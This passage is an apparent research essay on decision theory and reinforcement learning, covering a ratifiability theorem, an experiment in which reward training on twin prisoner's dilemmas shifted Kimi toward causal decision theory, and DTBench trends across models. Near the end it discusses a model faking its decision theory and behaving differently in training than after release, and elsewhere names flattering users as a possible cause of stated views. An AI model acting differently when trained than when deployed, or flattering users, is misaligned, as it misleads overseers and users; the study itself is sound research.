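The model resembles an NDP, since in both the environment depends on the agent's whole policy. But Cooper and colleagues relate it to a different model, which Oesterheld and Conitzer had used in 2022 to study a single player who forgets earlier moves. They mainly add dependants that aren't exact copies. Their reference list also includes a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, whose title is the claim that in certain environments every UDT policy is a CDT policy with thirding beliefs. They cite Bell and colleagues, along with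 three other works, for the ratificationist version of CDT. This citation is a mention, or at most the use of a definition. Oesterheld helped write both papers, so the earlier one may have influenced the later one in ways that aren't visible in the citations.

If the approach is sound, it weakens the case for a new decision theory, because a CDT agent with unusual beliefs about where it is could justify many of the policies UDT recommends. It would still reason differently from an FDT agent, which imagines changing the prediction and the act together. The CDT agent thinks it can change only one of them and isn't sure which.

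### Why the theorem left UDT alone

Supporters of UDT already believed that an agent that evaluates one action at a time will do badly when others can predict it. Arbital illustrates this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who can detect lies offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, you gain nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT agents would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind. Soares and Fallenstein had discussed choosing whole policies as a remedy for such failures in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), six years before the ratifiability theorem.

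To someone with these views, the theorem describes another agent that evaluates actions and gets 5 instead of 10. It doesn't contradict UDT, which recommends the optimal policy whether or not that policy is ratifiable. The opposite result would have been more awkward for UDT's supporters, because if ordinary learners always found the optimal policy, designers could get the behaviour UDT recommends without knowing anything about UDT.

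### The case for taking the theorem seriously

One can also argue that the theorem should have worried these theorists more. They want a theory for building artificial agents, which developers produce largely by training. If a common kind of training leads away from the recommended policy, the recommendation is incomplete until someone explains how to get an agent that follows it.

The difficulty is plainer in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A value-based learner that keeps separate estimates for each situation it can see will learn to take both boxes when both are full, because that pays $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 pays $1,000,000. A 99% accurate predictor then leaves box B empty in almost every round, and the learner ends up far poorer than if it had learned to leave the $1,000. In the ordinary version, a learner will take one box if the predictor foresees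 its acts. It won't do so here, because its estimates for the full boxes come only from rounds in which B was already full.

Demski's suggestion that agents should learn to be updateless makes the theorem harder to set aside, because anyone who suggests this has to say which learning method would work. The theorem rules out a familiar method when the predictor reads the learner's policy. Methods that evaluate whole policies might still work, but the theorem shows that an agent rewarded for its results won't necessarily become a one-boxer by itself.

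In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that theorists who stop assuming agents have accurate beliefs should replace that assumption with realistic guarantees about what agents can learn. Infra-Bayesian agents have such a guarantee for a limited class of problems. A designer who trains a program in the ordinary way would need to know when it, too, will reach the policy UDT recommends.

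## What experiments on language models have added

Unlike value-based learners, language models trained by reward can answer questions about which decision theory is correct, so researchers can check whether training changes their answers along with their choices. In 2026 a group tested this by rewarding Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for its choices in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Kimi learned to defect, as expected from work on simpler learners. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, which no theorem had predicted.

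### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both copies cooperate with the same probability p, but each draws its action separately. Whatever one copy does in a given round, the other cooperates with probability p, which gives these expected rewards:

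- Cooperating: 3p
- Defecting: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- The policy as a whole: p × 3p + (1 − p) × (1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

| Chance of cooperating (p) | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | The policy earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting always earns 1 + p more than cooperating, but the policy's average payoff rises with p all the way to 1, so the best policy is to always cooperate. A learner that compares actions will drift towards defection and end up earning 1 a round instead of 3, much as it ends up two-boxing when a predictor reads its policy.

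The result depends on the two copies drawing their random numbers separately. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, points out that two copies with the same random numbers would always act alike. Cooperating would then yield 3 and defecting 1, so the learner would cooperate. The commenter grants that nobody normally trains models this way.

### How the researchers trained Kimi

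*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes the reinforcement learning (RL) experiment. The researchers wrote 32 games in which each copy scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 in half of the games and 10 in the other half, and the cooperator lost 1. In one game, two market stallholders choose between keeping the standard price and slashing it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends on whether it mentions a river. The researchers told Kimi in the prompts that the other player was another instance of the same model with the same instructions. They avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised the problem.

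No second player took part. At each training step Kimi answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and that a lone defector gets 2:

- A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47.
- A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores 24/15 = 1.6.

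The average score is 0.75. The training method makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. It therefore favours defection in any group with mixed answers, and a group has no effect only when all 16 answers agree.

The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when Kimi's behaviour had settled. They published sample answers to the market-stall game. In the answer from the first step, Kimi changes its mind several times before holding its price, reasoning that an identical vendor will do the same. In the answer from the last step, it mentions that the other vendor is the same model but slashes its price, because that earns more whatever the other vendor does.

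### How Kimi's opinions changed

The researchers asked Kimi for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times. The 3.4-fold rise in answers naming CDT is far too large to be chance. Kimi's other favourites were mostly FDT and UDT, and EDT was less common.

They also used DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Emery Cooper checked all the answers. Of the questions, 407 have a correct answer, such as those that ask what a given theory recommends. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

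On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. One more answer, which had fitted neither theory, moved to CDT. The number of answers that agreed only with EDT fell by about 32%. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas between copies, the situation Kimi had trained in. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 concerned stag hunts, games in which cooperating pays best if the other player cooperates too.

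The remaining 3 were on abstract questions about the theories, but so were both of the answers that moved towards EDT. DTBench therefore gives good evidence that the change spread to new decision problems, but very little that it reached abstract questions. Evidence for the latter comes mainly from the 1,000 answers about Kimi's favourite theory.

Kimi's answers also depended on the wording. One DTBench question mentions a survey in which users of LessWrong, the forum where UDT originated, preferred one-boxing by about nine to one, and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. The researchers put this question to Kimi about 1,000 times before the training and 1,000 times after it, and asked two further questions 20 times each:

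| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with CDT, given the LessWrong survey | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Yes, it is irrational to cooperate with a twin | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Yes, LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating with a twin, so the last two answers are inconsistent. After training, Kimi called cooperation irrational when asked directly, but reasoned its way back to the forum's view when the question mentioned LessWrong. It is therefore hard to say that Kimi had a settled belief in CDT.

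The researchers mainly compared Kimi before and after training. They also tested whether the training had damaged its reasoning. Its score on the capability questions fell to just under 90%, a drop that is hard to distinguish from random variation. They did not report a control run, such as the same amount of training on the same games with rewards that favour cooperation, so part of the shift may come from practising prisoner's dilemmas rather than from the reward for defecting. They trained only one model, in games much simpler than any a company would use, and they present the result only as a demonstration that the effect can occur.

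### What the theorem predicts

Defection is the only ratifiable policy in these games, so the theorem of Bell and colleagues implies that a value-based learner that explores fully could settle only on defection. The theorem doesn't cover Kimi, because its training adjusted the policy directly and never estimated the values of actions, but the same reasoning applies. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so they face the same chance of a cooperative partner, and those that defect score higher. A commenter on the Kimi post noted that the same training would also teach a model to take both boxes when the predictor reads its policy.

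The theorem concerns the probabilities of actions, so it doesn't predict whether Kimi will endorse CDT. A model could learn to defect in these games while still saying, when asked, that FDT is correct. In the 2024 paper that introduced the DTBench questions, Oesterheld and several co-authors asked whether a language model trained in a Newcomb-like environment would come to favour CDT in general, even on abstract questions. They left the question open but conjectured that it might, and the Kimi experiment gives a first answer.

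It is a surprising answer in one respect, because an agent doesn't need CDT to defect. A footnote in the Kimi post explains that EDT's advice depends on how much the model knows about itself. If it knows its exact probability of cooperating, EDT recommends defection, just as it recommends two-boxing against a predictor who reads only the policy. The same can happen when the model knows nothing at all. Suppose it thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. With a payoff of 2 for a lone defector, these are the expected points:

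- Cooperating: 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- Defecting: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

EDT favours cooperation here only if the model is fairly sure that it nearly always acts the same way, whichever way that is.

The rewards were therefore consistent with both CDT and a self-aware version of EDT. Readers of the post disagreed about which of the two such training produces, and their arguments recall Eells's metatickles. One argued that the training method already accounts for the policy when it compares answers, like an EDT agent who has noticed the tickle. Another preferred to call the result CDT. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so the rewards could not have taught Kimi to prefer one to the other.

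The shift more likely came from the text Kimi was trained on before the experiment. Philosophers constantly use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate CDT, and the causal argument for defecting takes two lines, whereas the evidential one needs a theory of the agent's self-knowledge. One commenter suggested that this association explains the shift. If so, the result depended on the existing literature, and a model that had never been trained on text about CDT might have learned to defect without acquiring any view about decision theory.

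In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen gives a different reason to expect the shift, at least in a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode. If such a model gave up reward now because its choice was evidence that copies in other episodes would cooperate, training would weaken that tendency. Mallen also argues that the model would have no motive to protect its real decision theory by faking CDT. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog disputes the general conclusion, arguing that a model that understands its situation might notice that its actions aren't evidence about its surroundings during training but will be after its release. It could then defect during training and cooperate after release while following FDT throughout.

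### Why capable models favour EDT

Kimi's shift runs against a general trend. In late 2024 Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models that reason better about decision theory also agree more often with EDT, and the trend has continued. Across all models the DTBench team has tested, the correlation between capability scores and opposition to CDT is about 0.8. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly.

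"EDT" may be the wrong name for what these models favour. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each chose FDT all 100 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report about an earlier model, argues that a test built to separate EDT from CDT can't properly measure a trend towards FDT. The test's makers replied that EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of its questions, so the trend is equally good evidence for either.

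Cooper then set aside the questions that also tested other things and found 17 on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT at least some of the time. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so following FDT would not explain those departures. In one of the 13, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both theories would recommend smoking there. At least for this model, the departures look more like mistakes or a remaining tendency toward CDT than like FDT.

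Researchers and commenters have offered several explanations for the trend:

- **Training text.** LessWrong's users have written a great deal about decision theory, mostly in favour of one-boxing. A member of the DTBench team thinks Anthropic's models may have learned from this text or from writing that it influenced. The correlation is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models, though another commenter suggested that other companies train on Claude's output and pick up its opinions.
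- **Cooperative training.** Companies train models to work in teams, and a shared reward favours cooperation. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a team earns 6 if both copies cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always raises the total.
- **Pleasing the user.** People who ask about FDT are usually its supporters, and a model may give the answer that it expects them to want.
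- **Better understanding.** Models may favour EDT or FDT because they follow the arguments better.

The DTBench team also tested whether all models lean equally towards EDT and the capable ones are merely better at working out what it recommends, by comparing answers to capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. General capability still predicted a model's attitude after they allowed for how well the model understood the scenario, which counts against that explanation. The result doesn't show whether more capable models lean towards EDT because they understand the problems better or because of their training text, since a model that learns more from that text may also absorb more of the opinions in it.

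### Reasons for revision or facts about models

No one in these posts or the comments under them gives up or amends a thesis about rational choice because of the results. The DTBench team, which includes decision theorists, leaves the 130 attitude questions out of its index. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the scores, explains that these questions have no objectively correct answers. One of the benchmark's developers concluded from the trend towards EDT that companies probably weren't yet doing much of the kind of training that favours CDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between similar models, uses Newcomb-like questions only to measure how alike two models are. The measure is how often they choose the same answers, which two random guessers would do about 34% of the time.

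There is a strong case for treating the findings only as facts about models. Seventy steps of reward changed Kimi's opinion without anyone giving it an argument for CDT, and the same rewards would have had the same effect whether CDT was true or false. The point that a learner's behaviour is no evidence for a norm therefore applies even to a model that can state and defend the norm. Models without this training are also easily swayed. One reader reported that Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to disregard what philosophers think.

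Facts about models still matter to anyone who wants to build an agent that follows UDT. Suppose a model picks the policy it would want every copy to follow, where p is the probability of cooperating. If a lone defector gets 2, the policy's average payoff is exactly p, so the model always cooperates and training has no defections to reinforce. The Kimi post notes that this protection fails if a lone defector gets 4. The average is then 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is 75%. A model that follows the best policy will defect in about a quarter of its answers, those answers will score above average, and training will push it towards constant defection. In half of Kimi's games, a lone defector got 10, and the best policy was to cooperate only 56% of the time. The researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers so that it doesn't have to randomise internally.

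How much this should worry designers depends on what companies reward. A commenter thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to make copies of a model work well together. This would push the model's opinions towards EDT or FDT by the same mechanism that pushed Kimi's towards CDT. Others doubted this, because a company could teach a model to cooperate with its copies without giving it sensible views about any other Newcomb-like problem.

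The best argument for treating the findings as evidence about rationality relies on the trend across models, not on Kimi. The models that make the fewest mistakes about what CDT and EDT recommend reject CDT most often. When people who understand a question better tend to accept one answer, others have some reason to accept it too. A two-boxer can't dismiss this by saying the models misunderstand her theory, since Claude Fable 5 gets nearly every capability question right.

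She can say that the models aren't independent judges. If they learned their opinions from the same few authors, their agreement adds little to what those authors had already argued. One could test this by training models on text that leaves out the case for one-boxing and checking whether the capable ones still reject CDT. Even if they did, that would only show that there is probably a good argument against CDT, which philosophers would still have to find and judge.

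A one-boxer might also use the Kimi experiment to explain away the appeal of two-boxing as a habit people learn when they are rewarded for outdoing others whose choices don't depend on theirs. But a two-boxer could likewise attribute the appeal of one-boxing to rewards for teamwork, and an experiment on Kimi can't show how people acquire either intuition.
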